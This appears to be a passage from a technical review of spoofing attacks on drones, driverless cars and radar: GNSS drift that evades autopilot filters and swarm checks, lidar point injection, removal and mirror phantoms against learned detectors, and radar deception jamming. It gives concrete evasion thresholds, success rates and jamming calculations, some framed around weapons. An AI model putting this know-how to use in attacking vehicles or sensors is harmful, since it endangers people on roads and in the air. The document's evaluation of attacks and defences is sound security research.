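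A conventional path-follower leaves its route by a distance roughly proportional to the same bias. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, Park and Yoo (2026) slowly shifted the satellite position of a simulated drone running the ArduPilot autopilot. As the shift grew, the drone moved 1.10, 3.38 and 5.62 metres off its route, almost exactly one metre for each metre of false position. Its telemetry showed no error and its built-in alarms did not go off. A designer who knows the largest bias the filter will miss can therefore keep the route that far from every building. That margin may not be enough for a learned policy, because the error can also change which way the drone goes around a building.

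The fairer comparison would be with a conventional drone whose separate avoidance loop brakes for whatever the depth camera shows, wherever the goal is. That loop should keep working under GPS spoofing. The Korean team flew neither kind of conventional drone, so its case against the learned design is based on the network's structure.

### An attack that stays inside the autopilot's limits

In the first test, the attacker could set the position input to any value and searched for one that made the policy fly the drone toward a nearby obstacle. The simulated drone reversed course and crashed. This attack bypasses the navigation filter, and the attacker needs the policy's parameters, the drone's true position and a good estimate of what its depth camera sees.

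The second attacker knows only the drone's true position and has to get false fixes through the filter. To test what this attacker could achieve, the team fed false readings to the PX4 autopilot in a simulator. A slow, steady drift in the readings moved the autopilot's position estimate at about 1 metre per second without triggering a rejection. The paper gives step sizes that differ by a factor of ten between passages, but the plotted drift of 0.00035 degrees (39 metres) in 35 seconds supports the slower rate.

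The team reports that spoofing can keep PX4's test ratio under 0.2, below the limit of 1. ArduPilot's developers say values under 0.3 are typical of normal flight, so if the two autopilots' ratios are comparable, a threshold low enough to catch this drift would also reject many genuine fixes.

The team then limited the change in the false position to 0.1 metre per decision and flew the policy in AirSim, a simulator with realistic scenery. The drone started 100 metres from an obstacle, with the goal 150 metres away, directly behind the obstacle or 30 metres to one side. The drift in the false position made the goal appear to move toward the obstacle, and the drone hit the obstacle in both arrangements.

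These are example flights. The team reports no rates of collisions or missed goals, with or without spoofing, so the study doesn't show how often the attack would work or how often the policy crashes without it. The team ran the policy and PX4 in separate simulations and carried only the 1-metre-per-second limit from one to the other. In a real drone, the policy's manoeuvres change the accelerations the filter uses for its predictions, which could make the drift easier or harder to hide.

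It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from learning. At an illustrative speed of 5 metres a second, the drone reaches the obstacle in 20 seconds, by which time the false offset has grown to 20 metres. The straight route to the goal on the side passes about 20 metres from the obstacle's centre, so a sideways drift of that size would put a path-follower with no learning in the same place.

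### An alarm from the policy's own value estimates

Reinforcement learning often trains a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates how much more reward the drone will collect if it takes a given action in its current situation. The drone doesn't need the critic to fly, but in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, Panda and Guo (2025) keep it running to detect spoofing.

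The simulated drone flies to a goal past a moving obstacle. The reward includes a penalty for the remaining distance, and in normal flights the critic's estimate climbs toward zero as the drone approaches the goal. At 100 seconds the attacker begins to pull the reported position toward a fixed point, over 50 time steps. The critic's estimate then stays low.

To turn this into an alarm, Panda and Guo use Bayesian change-point detection. At every step the software considers each possible run length, meaning the number of steps since the signal last changed its behaviour. It updates the probability of each by

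P(run grows to l + 1) ∝ P(run was l) × (1 − H) × p(q | run l)

where q is the newest estimate from the critic, p is the likelihood of that value given the average over the run so far, and H is the assumed chance of a change at any step. While the flight is normal, the long run predicts each new value well and keeps most of the probability. After a change, a run that started only a few steps ago predicts better, because its average contains only recent values. The alarm sounds when the most probable run length falls below a threshold.

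Panda and Guo report close to perfect accuracy over 20 test flights. A recurrent network trained on normal flights raised more false alarms, while a simpler statistical test and thresholds on signal properties missed more attacks. They present the results in bar charts without a table of rates, and 20 flights are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

The attack Panda and Guo chose also suits their detector. Once the reported position settles at a fixed point, the drone appears to make no progress toward its goal, which the critic has learned to score as bad. In Park and Yoo's test, the ArduPilot drone drifted away while its reported position showed it exactly on course. A critic that received those positions might well have scored the flight normally. Panda and Guo's simulation also computes position from satellite ranges alone, with no inertial filter. A conventional consistency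 test is designed to catch a position that stops moving while the accelerometers and gyroscopes register flight, but they did not include that test among their comparisons.

The idea remains attractive because it takes few resources and checks what matters, which is whether the flight is going as predicted from the policy's training. It seems best suited to detecting attacks that make the mission look worse, but wind, a new kind of obstacle or a weak battery could also do that.

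### Training on disturbed observations

A spoofing alarm helps only if the drone has another way to navigate. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) instead try to train a policy that still reaches its goal when the position it receives is false.

The drone in this study has no depth camera. It locates other aircraft by subtracting its own position from the positions they broadcast. A false reading of its own position therefore changes its apparent distance from all of them, and no other sensor reveals the error. The policy sets three parameters of a conventional steering formula, which control how strongly obstacles repel the drone, how strongly the goal attracts it and which way it turns.

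Training begins with a contest in which a second network contributes a tenth of every action and tries to make the drone fail. The drone then flies through a curriculum of falsified observations. At each stage, software uses the gradients of an ordinary policy to compute the small change in observation that does the most harm, within a limit that rises from stage to stage. The difficulty is that a critic retrained on distorted inputs tends to lose what it knew. Panda and colleagues therefore track its temporal-difference error:

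error = reward received + γ × (estimated value of the next state) − (estimated value of this one)

Here γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Each stage of training adjusts the critic to keep the distribution of these errors close to that of the previous stage. The distance between the two distributions is the average gap between matching entries after both sets of errors are sorted. The adaptation took about 2.35 hours on a desktop graphics card and adds no computation in flight.

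None of the training disturbances imitated GPS spoofing, so the tests show whether the robustness carries over to it. With a constant false offset, the adapted policy reached its goal within 500 steps in about 99 to 100 percent of flights at all air traffic densities. The best of the other policies trained for robustness did so in about 20 to 24 percent. An ordinary policy with no robustness training did better than those, though still far worse than the adapted one, so training for the wrong disturbance can evidently be worse than no robustness training.

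The success rate counts arrivals, so a drone that collided on the way could still count as a success. Panda and colleagues separately compared policies from different training stages, using eight moving obstacles and a constant spoofing offset, and the adapted policy had the lowest median number of conflicts. They used conflicts to choose which stage to keep, so spoofing had some influence on which policy they selected, although it was not part of the training.

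The offset in that comparison was only 0.05 units, on a course about 13 units long. A conventional path-follower would have arrived 0.05 units off target. If the main test used a similar offset, the failure of the other policies is better evidence that they are brittle than that spoofing is powerful.

Panda and colleagues also tried a moving offset that makes the drone seem farther from a nearby obstacle than it is, with limits on how fast the offset can change. Most policies eventually reached the goal. The adapted policy took up to about 22 percent fewer steps, at the median, than the best robust alternative, and had the smallest gap between apparent and true clearance. Panda and colleagues interpret the smaller gap as more accurate perception. But the spoofing starts only when the drone comes close to an obstacle, so the gap may be smaller because the adapted policy kept its distance and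 was spoofed less.

They also prove that the drop in performance is bounded if the attack leaves the distribution of errors close to that of the final training stage. The guarantee depends mostly on this condition, and an operator cannot check in advance that an unknown attack will meet it.

### Swarms and the shift that neighbours cannot see

Drones that fly together can check one another's satellite positions by measuring the distances between them with short-range radio and comparing these with the distances the positions imply. If an attacker spoofs one drone, its satellite position no longer fits its neighbours' measurements. If one transmitter sends the same false signals to all of them, every receiver computes nearly the same position, so the implied distances fall to nearly zero and no longer match the measured ones.

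Park and Yoo examine an attacker who avoids both giveaways by moving every reported position by the same amount. If drone i is really at xᵢ and the attacker adds an offset b to every position, the difference between two reported positions is (xᵢ + b) − (xⱼ + b) = xᵢ − xⱼ, which is the true difference. A detector that uses only these differences and measured distances receives the same input with or without the attack, so no such detector, including a trained network, could find it. In simulation, one published method flagged 1.7 percent of attacked flights, although its threshold was set to flag 5 percent of flights that were not attacked.

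Comparing neighbours does not reveal the attack, but each drone still has its own inertial sensors. A monitor that Park and Yoo ran afterwards on the raw differences in ArduPilot's filter caught all 20 attacked flights at every drift rate from 2 to 20 centimetres per second, with one false alarm in ten clean flights. ArduPilot's built-in alarms caught none of the attacks. Even a working monitor can only alert the swarm that its position is wrong.

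To recover the position, some of the drones need an absolute reference, such as a camera that recognises landmarks at known coordinates or a fixed radio beacon. Such a reference drifts too, and Park and Yoo derive how slow an attack must be to hide in that drift. Suppose the reference drifts at a rate γ over a flight of length T, and the attacker starts at time tₛ and shifts the satellite position at a rate v. With no attack, the two positions end up γT apart, so the alarm threshold has to sit there. In the worst case the reference drifts in the same direction as the attack, which hides a further γT of the attacker's shift. The attack becomes visible only if v(T − tₛ) − γT exceeds γT, which gives

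v > 2γ / (1 − tₛ/T)

The simulated attack began a quarter of the way through the flight, so the formula predicts a limit of 2.67γ. The measured limit was 2.66γ plus 1.3 centimetres per second for ordinary sensor noise. With a reference that drifts at 3 centimetres per second, an attacker could therefore push the swarm at about 9 centimetres per second unnoticed, moving it 5.6 metres in the remaining minute of an 80-second flight.

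The limit applies when the detector checks only the size of the gap and the attacker shifts the position at a constant rate. A detector that tracks the gap over time can notice when the drift changes slope, unless the attack starts when the reference starts to drift and has the same shape as that drift. If the attacker makes most of the shift at the end, detection takes more than five times as long.

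If at least three drones have position references and don't lie in a straight line, the swarm can work out its shape from the measured distances between drones and fit that shape to the referenced positions. In a simulation of eight ArduPilot drones, four of them with references, a false drift of about 10 metres left the other four with a median error of 0.39 metres. The method worked when an attacker corrupted a quarter of the references but failed when half were corrupted. Camera references worked only within about 4 metres of the landmarks' coverage in the simulated scene, which severely restricts drones crossing unfamiliar ground.

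### Parallax from a nearby transmitter

An exactly uniform shift is an idealisation. A companion paper, *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (Park and Yoo, 2026), examines what traces a buildable version would leave. It uses as its model GNSS-WASP, a published attack that imitates each satellite with a separate transmitter, placed a few kilometres from the swarm in that satellite's direction. The two papers disagree on whether a single transmitter can preserve the formation. The first accepts an analysis in which it can do so exactly for up to nine receivers, while the second holds that the formation collapses.

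A real satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away, so its signal crosses a small swarm as a practically flat wave. The wave from an attacker's transmitter at a much shorter distance d is curved. It travels about q²/(2d) farther to reach a drone at distance q from the swarm's centre, measured across the line of sight, than to reach the centre itself. For a swarm 90 metres wide and a transmitter 5 kilometres away, the extra path at the edge is 45²/10,000, or about 20 centimetres. The attacker can delay each transmitter's signal, but the delay is the same for every drone, so it cannot remove the curvature.

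Twenty centimetres is less than the noise in one range measurement, which Park and Yoo set at 30 centimetres. Their test therefore pools ranges from all the drones and satellites over ten seconds, together with Doppler measurements, which give the rate at which each range changes. If the transmitters fly along with the swarm, Doppler helps only when the formation turns, because the drones then move at different velocities and the curvature affects the Doppler measurements too.

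The table gives the share of ten-second windows in which 16 simulated drones detected the attack from 5 kilometres, at two times of day with different satellites overhead. The last column shows the best result of the relative-position check that the GNSS-WASP paper proposes as a defence against its attack.

| Flight and Doppler receiver | Parallax test | Position check |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, ordinary | 18% and 59% | at most 3% |
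| Straight, precise | 14% and 61% | at most 5% |
| Turning, ordinary | 48% and 88% | at most 1% |
| Turning, precise | 100% and 100% | at most 1% |

Both methods were set to raise a false alarm in about one window in 512, or once in 85 minutes of continuous testing. Moving the swarm slowly doesn't help the attacker, because the curvature depends on the distance to the transmitters, not on the size of the shift. Placing the transmitters farther away does help, because in straight flight the 90-metre swarm fails to detect the attack in more than half of the windows once they are beyond 3.4 to 5.6 kilometres. That range grows with the square of the swarm's width and is 42 to 65 kilometres for a 300-metre swarm.

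The test detects a nearby source but cannot correct the position, since a false shift of a kilometre changes the transmitters' directions by only 0.003 degrees. It also misses a ground array that recreates the satellites' signals on one horizontal plane if all the drones fly at the same height, though height differences of about a metre either way expose the array. Receiver errors that persist for two seconds or more look much like the curvature, and in straight flight they cut detection to 12 percent or less. A turn combined with precise Doppler measurements restores detection. Park and Yoo have not measured how long such errors last in the small receivers that drones carry, but they propose to do so by feeding recorded and counterfeit signals through cables into the receivers of a swarm on the ground.

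## Fake and missing lidar points against learned object detectors

Lidar, like a GNSS receiver, measures distance by timing a signal, so an attacker can jam or spoof it in similar ways. Each infrared pulse travels to the target and back, so

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

An echo from a car 15 metres away returns after 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres. The lidar repeats this measurement at many horizontal and vertical angles, and each echo becomes a point with a position and a brightness. One full sweep produces a point cloud, and the driving systems in this section collect about ten a second.

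An ordinary lidar receiver cannot check where light came from. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains that any light arriving while the receiver is active looks like a legitimate echo. If an attacker's flash arrives 67 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar records a surface 10 metres away, where there is only air. The false point lies in the direction the lidar was pointing at that moment, and the attacker's timing sets its distance.

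Point injection adds enough false points, in a suitable arrangement, to look like an object. It can make a detector report a vehicle that does not exist, which causes needless braking in a driverless car and would waste a shot in a weapon. Point removal suppresses the true echoes, usually by flooding the receiver with pulses at a much higher rate than the lidar's own. The real echo is lost among the false ones, and the points in that sector scatter over random distances or disappear when the sensor filters out noise. The detector can then miss a real vehicle, which causes a collision in a driverless car and would let a weapon's target escape.

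### Attacks on real lidars

In 2015, researchers showed they could relay a lidar's pulses back to it to create false points, and in 2017 another group placed such points close to the victim. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, repeated the 2017 attack on Velodyne's 16-beam VLP-16 with a laser that could match the lidar's firing rate. According to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), they concluded that the learned detector made spoofing difficult. False points placed without regard to the network seldom looked enough like a vehicle, so Cao and colleagues used the model to compute arrangements of points meant to be detected as one.

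Later attacks required less knowledge of the detector. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, used 140 points in a structured arrangement. PLA-LiDAR, a 2023 attack, could inject up to 4,200 points. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), the attacker records a real object with a lidar of the same model as the victim's and replays the recording, which requires no knowledge of the detector. The attack produced false detections at rates of 51 to 98 percent on two older networks. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomLiDAR*, used electromagnetic interference instead of a laser to disturb the lidar's internal circuits.

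To draw a shape with a laser, the attacker has to know when the lidar will fire. The VLP-16 fires in a fixed sequence, but many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognisable pattern (a fingerprint). Manufacturers added both features to stop lidars interfering with each other. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine lidars and three major types of detector. An earlier version of the study, *Revisiting LiDAR Spoofing Attack Capabilities against Object Detection*, reports that the assumptions behind previous attacks failed on all eight lidars newer than the VLP-16. Injecting false points therefore became much harder, but removing real ones did not, because a flood of pulses doesn't have to arrive at an exact moment. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds* also reports that the new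 features largely deter false objects but that lasers can still hide real ones.

In early tests of the flooding attack, the group removed more than 72 percent of the points in a 10 by 10 metre area. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, then built a system that tracks a moving vehicle and aims the laser at its lidar. Their adapted attack fires only while the lidar is scanning the object to be hidden, and also works on lidars with fingerprinting. The runs meant to cause a collision were at 5 km/h, at night, on a closed private road and with a person driving. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, argue that weather, sensor noise and the difficulty of reproducing results limit spoofing outside controlled conditions. They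 consider the specially shaped physical objects they study to be the greater threat.

### The ATLAS benchmark

Researchers tried most of these attacks on detectors from 2018 to 2021. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors, most of them newer, on simulated versions of both attacks. They altered recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset, which Waymo's cars collected on public roads. They used 195 drives of about 20 seconds each, in twelve versions, for a total of more than 460,000 point clouds. The simulated attack switches on and off every 32 frames, or 3.2 seconds.

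For injection, the team took the lidar points of real vehicles from the dataset and placed them 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car and up to 3 metres to either side. The easy setting uses 100 to 200 points, about what early spoofers achieved, and the hard one uses 500 to 1,000, well within PLA-LiDAR's limit. The phantom vehicle either moves with the car, as if the attacker were driving alongside, or stays at one spot on the road. Software works out which points each beam would have recorded, so a false point hides anything behind it on the same beam and is hidden by anything in front of it.

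To simulate a removal attack, the team deleted points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide, centred on a real vehicle. The share of points deleted follows measurements by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, falling from 100 percent in a 20-degree sector to 90 percent at 50 and 60 degrees. The simulated attack also fails at random, at a rate that depends on distance, because the real equipment sometimes misses the lidar's pulse and doesn't fire.

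The table shows the results for the hard injection settings and the widest removal sector. The clean score is mean average precision on Waymo's harder grading. It runs from 0 to 100, rewarding the detector for finding real objects and penalising it for false ones. An injection succeeds if the detector draws a box on the phantom, and a removal succeeds if it draws none on the real vehicle. A box counts only if the volume it shares with the correct box is at least 0.7 of the volume the two cover together.

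| Detector | Frames used | Clean score | Phantom fixed to the road | Phantom moving with the car | Removal, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 10% | 77% |
| LoGoNet | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 12% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 23% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 20% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 28% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 29% | 59% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 35% | 53% |
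| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 39% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 35% | 50% |

Detectors that do better on clean data tend to miss fewer vehicles when an attacker removes lidar points, but they also tend to accept more phantom objects when an attacker injects points. The ranking of the nine detectors by robustness to removal is nearly the reverse of their ranking by robustness to injection. LoGoNet, which also uses camera images, did not resist phantoms on the road any better than the single-frame lidar-only detectors.

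Removal succeeded more often than injection against most detectors. The exceptions were MSF-8f and PTT, against which the widest removal sector and the phantoms fixed to the road succeeded equally often. When the attack removed every point in a 20-degree sector, eight of the nine detectors missed at least 99 percent of the attacked vehicles. Widening the sector to 60 degrees weakened the attack because a tenth of the points survived, which was often enough for a detection.

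Injecting phantoms barely changes a detector's ordinary accuracy score. PTT accepted half the phantoms on the road and still scored 74.9, the same as on clean data, because each frame contains at most one phantom among many real vehicles. A buyer who chose a detector by this score, even on attacked data, would pick one of the most easily fooled. A stricter confidence threshold would not eliminate the phantoms, because in most settings at least a fifth of them had confidence above 0.7.

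### Why better detectors accept more phantoms

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, a detector that combines several frames adds them together late in its processing, without checking the newest frame against the older ones, so evidence for a persistent phantom accumulates. Second, detectors are commonly trained with ground-truth sampling, in which engineers cut vehicles out of labelled scenes and paste their points into other scenes to give the network more examples. A pasted vehicle may stand where a real one would be hidden or would cast a different shadow. An injected phantom is similar, so a detector that learned well from pasted vehicles may have learned to accept it.

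The table gives some support to the first. CenterPoint accepted 32 percent of the phantoms on the road when it used one frame and 45 percent when it used four. DSVT has a higher clean score than the four-frame CenterPoint but accepted only 37 percent, so the number of frames predicts the result better than accuracy does here. When the phantom moves with the car, accuracy also seems to matter. Among single-frame detectors, the least accurate accepted 10 percent of these phantoms and the most accurate accepted 28 percent. The nine results are not independent, because three of the four detectors that use several frames are built on the fourth, CenterPoint-4f.

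Zhang and colleagues tested their explanations by adding a memory module at the start of PHiM's processing. The module predicts which parts of the surroundings should be occupied and drops new points that are unlikely given that prediction. Removal then succeeded slightly less often, for example 82 percent of the time instead of 87 at 60 degrees. Injection succeeded more often in five of the six settings, and its success rate rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points across all six. Because the module works within a single frame, they conclude that errors accumulating over time are unlikely to be the cause and that ground-truth sampling is the better explanation.

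That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The module also raised PHiM's clean score from 49 to 54 after training on a twentieth of the data, so the experiment mostly repeats the pattern it was meant to explain. To test the role of ground-truth sampling, the team would have had to train the same detector with and without it, which they did not do. Weak and strong detectors also commonly use ground-truth sampling, so it can explain the difference between them only if the strong ones learn more from it.

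Two other things could explain why more accurate detectors are fooled more often. The phantoms are recordings of real vehicles, so a detector that is better at recognising vehicles should also be better at recognising phantoms. The scoring may also favour poor detectors. Suppose a phantom is 4.5 metres long and a detector draws a box of the right size but 0.8 metres too far forward. The overlap is then 3.7 ÷ 5.3, just under the 0.7 threshold, so ATLAS counts the phantom as rejected, although a car would still brake for it. A more accurate detector places its box correctly and counts as fooled. Scoring with a lower overlap threshold would show how much of the trend comes from this.

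A similar problem affects removal, because a missed vehicle counts as a success for the attacker even if the detector would have missed it anyway. The effect is probably small. In a test with a 40-degree sector, the attack's success rate against CenterPoint-4f rose to about 90 percent when all four frames were attacked and fell to about 15 percent with the first clean frame. Against PTT it fell from about 85 percent to 10. Ordinary misses can account for no more than the rates after the first clean frame, which are far below those under attack. The drop also shows that these detectors rely mainly on the newest frame, so they recover quickly, but earlier frames give them little protection while the attack lasts.

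All of ATLAS is simulated, and Zhang and colleagues say that tests with real spoofing equipment are still needed. The injection results also assume that the attacker can fake a complete vehicle in the point cloud. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues found that this assumption mostly fails on lidars with randomised timing. Detectors become more vulnerable to injection as they improve, but newer sensors protect against injection best, so the removal results are more relevant to current equipment.

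### Removing fewer points

Flooding a wide sector takes power and can overheat the attacker's equipment. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) examines whether an attacker needs to remove all of a vehicle's points. It uses integrated gradients, a method that moves the points step by step from a reference position to their real ones and adds up how strongly the detector's score responds to each point along the way. Summing the results over thousands of scenes gives a map of the parts of a vehicle that the detector depends on. For cars at 5 to 8 metres, these were mostly the edges and corners, where most lidar points fall.

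The team then divided the space around each car into sectors one degree wide and disturbed the most important ones first. On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, disturbing 20 sectors hid 97 percent of the cars, while imitations of earlier attacks hid 73 and 78 percent with the same number of sectors. The new attack matched the earlier ones with half as many sectors. For pedestrians, disturbing three sectors hid 97 percent, against about 74 percent.

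Computing the map requires a detector's internal gradients, but a map made from one network also worked on another. With 30 sectors, the map from PointPillars hid 95 percent of cars from SECOND, more than SECOND's own map did. An attacker could therefore build the map from a public network instead of the victim's. However, both networks date from 2018–2019, and the team deleted or moved points in recorded data without firing a laser. Simulated errors of up to 5 degrees reduced the success rate only slightly.

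### Mirrors instead of lasers

Mirrors can fool a lidar without the precise aiming that a laser spoofer needs to hit a small, moving receiver. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used ordinary glass mirrors that cost about $60 in total. A pulse that strikes a mirror bounces on to another surface and returns by the same route. The lidar calculates position as if the light had travelled in a straight line, so it records a point behind the mirror, at the combined length of the two legs. For example, a mirror 5 metres away that reflects a wall another 4 metres off produces a phantom point 9 metres away. If the mirror instead sends the pulse into the sky, nothing comes back, and whatever stands behind the mirror is missing from the scan.

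Researchers parked a Kia Soul with a 128-beam Ouster lidar 4 metres from a half-metre-tall traffic cone and put a 60 by 40 centimetre mirror between them. The cone vanished from the point cloud at all four mirror angles they tried. To create a phantom object, they stood a panel of mirror tiles at a junction. The car ran the CenterPoint detector in the open-source Autoware driving software. With two tiles, the detector reported an unknown object. With four tiles it reported a car with 65 percent confidence, and with six tiles the confidence rose to 74 percent. When the software drove the car at 8 km/h towards the six tiles, the car stopped for the phantom at each of three mirror angles.

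These trials were few and slow, and they used one family of lidar in dry weather. The result depended on the angle, and at 30 degrees the phantom appeared only when the car was within a few metres. The attacker must also know the vehicle's route in advance, which is easier on a road than in the air. But the mirrors transmit nothing, so looking for a foreign laser won't reveal the attack.

### What the defences missed

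Sensor makers can change the pulses a lidar sends. Random timing prevents an attacker from arranging fake points into shapes but does not stop a flood of pulses, and *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) notes that neither random timing nor fingerprinting prevented missed pedestrians. It proposes training a network to reconstruct the scene from the full record of received light, in which traces of the true echo may survive. The chip in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* chooses random parameters for every shot, so an attacker who knows the design still cannot predict them. Even a perfect fingerprint would not help against a mirror, because the returning light is the lidar's own pulse.

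Other defences examine the point cloud. A real car blocks the laser, so there should be no points behind it. Sun and colleagues' CARLO looks for phantoms that break this rule, and Shadow-Catcher examines the shadow an object should cast. Both are well suited to detecting a phantom of 140 points, because many beams still pass through it. A phantom made from a full recording of a vehicle blocks about as many beams as a real vehicle. ATLAS simulates this kind of phantom, but its team did not test these defences.

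CARLO checks each frame separately, so an attacker can exploit it by making each frame plausible. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) proposes also using earlier frames, since a vehicle that appears from nowhere is suspicious. The check works best when a phantom vehicle first appears, because one that stays at the same spot on the road for three seconds behaves like a parked car.

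Removing a vehicle's points defeats all of these checks, because a detector that misses the vehicle draws no box to check. One proposed defense looks for shadows with no visible object in front of them. You et al. built their own version, as the original code was not public, and ran it on 7,481 scenes without any attack. It raised a false alarm in 61 percent of them, mostly because it mistook naturally sparse background for a shadow.

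Yahia and colleagues fitted a thermal camera to counter mirror attacks. The mirror appeared as a cool rectangle on warm asphalt, and the place where the lidar reported a car was no warmer than the ground. The contrast between the mirror and the road would fade when they are at similar temperatures.

### Clustering, and military lidar

A conventional obstacle detector, which needs no training, removes the ground points, groups the remaining points that lie close together, and reports any group above a minimum size as an obstacle. Injection should be easier against such a detector, since the false points need only be close together, not resemble a vehicle. That fits Cao and colleagues' finding that the learned detector hindered their attack. Removal may be harder. If 90 percent of a vehicle's 800 points disappear, the remaining 80 could easily exceed the minimum size, even if a network no longer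 detects them as a car. Both kinds of detector fail if every point disappears.

ATLAS contains no clustering detector, so this comparison is based on how the methods work. However, conventional processing did fail in Yahia and colleagues' trials. The map of occupied space, which does not depend on recognizing vehicles, marked cells behind the mirror as occupied even with two tiles, when the network could not identify the object. When the cone was hidden, the software that separates ground from obstacles classified the redirected echoes as flat road. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes a spoofing attack on a real robot that found its position by scan matching, which is also geometric and aligns each new point cloud with earlier ones or a map. The attack targets the places where this alignment is most sensitive to false points.

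None of the experiments in this section used a military lidar, a weapon or a detector trained on military vehicles. Some weapons do carry lidar, such as the Russian V2U drone, but these studies did not measure how often an attack on one would succeed. The geometry might favour the defender. A drone in its final approach flies towards its target, so a laser on the targeted vehicle would point almost straight at the lidar, from within the sector to be emptied. But the defender would have to find and track a small drone, probably at much higher speed than in the removal trials, and the laser pulses would reveal the vehicle's position to any camera sensitive to that wavelength. Labelled lidar recordings of enemy armour are presumably scarcer than those of cars, which would give engineers more reason to use ground-truth sampling. If Zhang and colleagues are right about its effect, the resulting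 detectors would be more easily fooled by phantoms.

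## Radar deception against learned target recognition

A radar times radio echoes the way a lidar times light, so an attacker can again hide the real echo or supply a false one. *Radar Compound Jamming Recognition Based on Image Segmentation* distinguishes noise jamming, which looks like random electromagnetic noise, from deception jamming, which imitates a target's echo. Deception jamming is a form of spoofing, although radar engineers seldom use that word. Compound jamming combines noise and deception jamming at the same time.

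### Noise, and copies of the radar's own pulse

A jammer carried by the target has an advantage over the radar. The radar's pulse spreads out on the way to the target and the echo spreads again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. The jammer's signal makes only one trip and weakens with the square. The jamming-to-signal ratio at the radar is therefore

J/S = 4πR² × Pⱼ / (Pᵣ × σ)

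where R is the distance, Pⱼ and Pᵣ are the powers that the jammer and the radar direct at each other (transmitter power times antenna gain), and σ is the target's radar cross section, the area that describes how strongly it reflects. In an invented example, a radar directs 100 megawatts at an aircraft with a cross section of 5 square metres, 20 kilometres away. A jammer that directs only 100 watts back is about 1,000 times (30 dB) stronger than the echo.

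The radar's matched filter offsets much of the noise's advantage by concentrating the echo but not the noise. For a pulse that lasts 10 microseconds and sweeps through 100 megahertz, the gain is 10 × 100 = 1,000. The echo and the noise are then about equal at 20 kilometres, and at 10 kilometres the echo is four times as strong as the noise.

Noise uses the jammer's power inefficiently because it does not match the radar's pulse. A digital radio frequency memory avoids this problem. *Physics-Guided Variational Causal Intervention Network for Few-Shot Radar Jamming Recognition* describes how it replicates and manipulates the radar's signal to create highly realistic false targets. The matched filter concentrates the copy just as it concentrates a real echo, so in the example a tenth of a watt would be enough to equal the aircraft's echo.

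*Intelligent Radar Jamming Recognition in Open Set Environment* (2022) describes several variants of radar deception. Range-gate pull-off produces one false target at the wrong distance. The jammer typically covers the real echo with a stronger copy and then lengthens the copy's delay, so that the tracker follows the copy away from the aircraft. Each microsecond of extra delay puts the false target 150 metres farther away. Velocity-gate pull-off works the same way, but changes the frequency shift that the radar uses to calculate speed. An interrupted-sampling repeater records slices of the pulse and retransmits them, which can create a row of false targets.

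### A threshold that follows the noise

A radar sorts its returns into cells by distance, and often also by speed, and has to decide for each cell whether it contains an echo. With a fixed threshold, any rise in the noise would fill the screen with false alarms. A constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detector instead averages the power in neighbouring reference cells and sets the threshold at a multiple, α, of that average. In the standard model of receiver noise, the probability P that a cell with nothing in it exceeds the threshold is (1 + α/N)⁻ᴺ, where N is the number of reference cells. Solving for the multiple gives

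α = N × (P^(−1/N) − 1)

With 16 reference cells and a false-alarm probability of one in a million, P^(−1/16) is 2.371 and α is 16 × 1.371, or about 22. If the noise level were known exactly, a multiple of 13.8 would be enough. α has to be larger because the radar estimates the noise from only 16 cells.

The noise level cancels out of this formula. A jammer that raises the noise equally in every cell raises the threshold by the same factor, so the false-alarm rate stays the same, but weak echoes no longer reach the threshold. For a target whose echo fluctuates randomly and averages S times the noise, the standard model gives a detection probability of (1 + α/(N(1 + S)))⁻ᴺ. The table applies the model to an echo that averages 100 times the unjammed noise.

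| Conditions around the tested cell | Chance of detecting the target | False alarms per million empty cells |
|---|---|---|
| No jamming | 81% | 1 |
| Noise 10 times higher everywhere | 15% | 1 |
| Noise 100 times higher everywhere | 0.02% | 1 |
| Noise 10 times higher in the tested cell and half the reference cells | 35% | about 360 |
| An equally strong echo in one reference cell | 34% | under 0.1 |
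| Equally strong echoes in four reference cells | 3% | under 0.1 |

Uniform noise reduces detections, but it also raises the radar's noise estimate, so the radar can detect the interference. The cases in the last three rows break the assumption that the reference cells resemble the tested one. At the edge of a patch of noise, the average is too low and false alarms increase. Strong echoes in the reference cells raise the average and hide the target between them.

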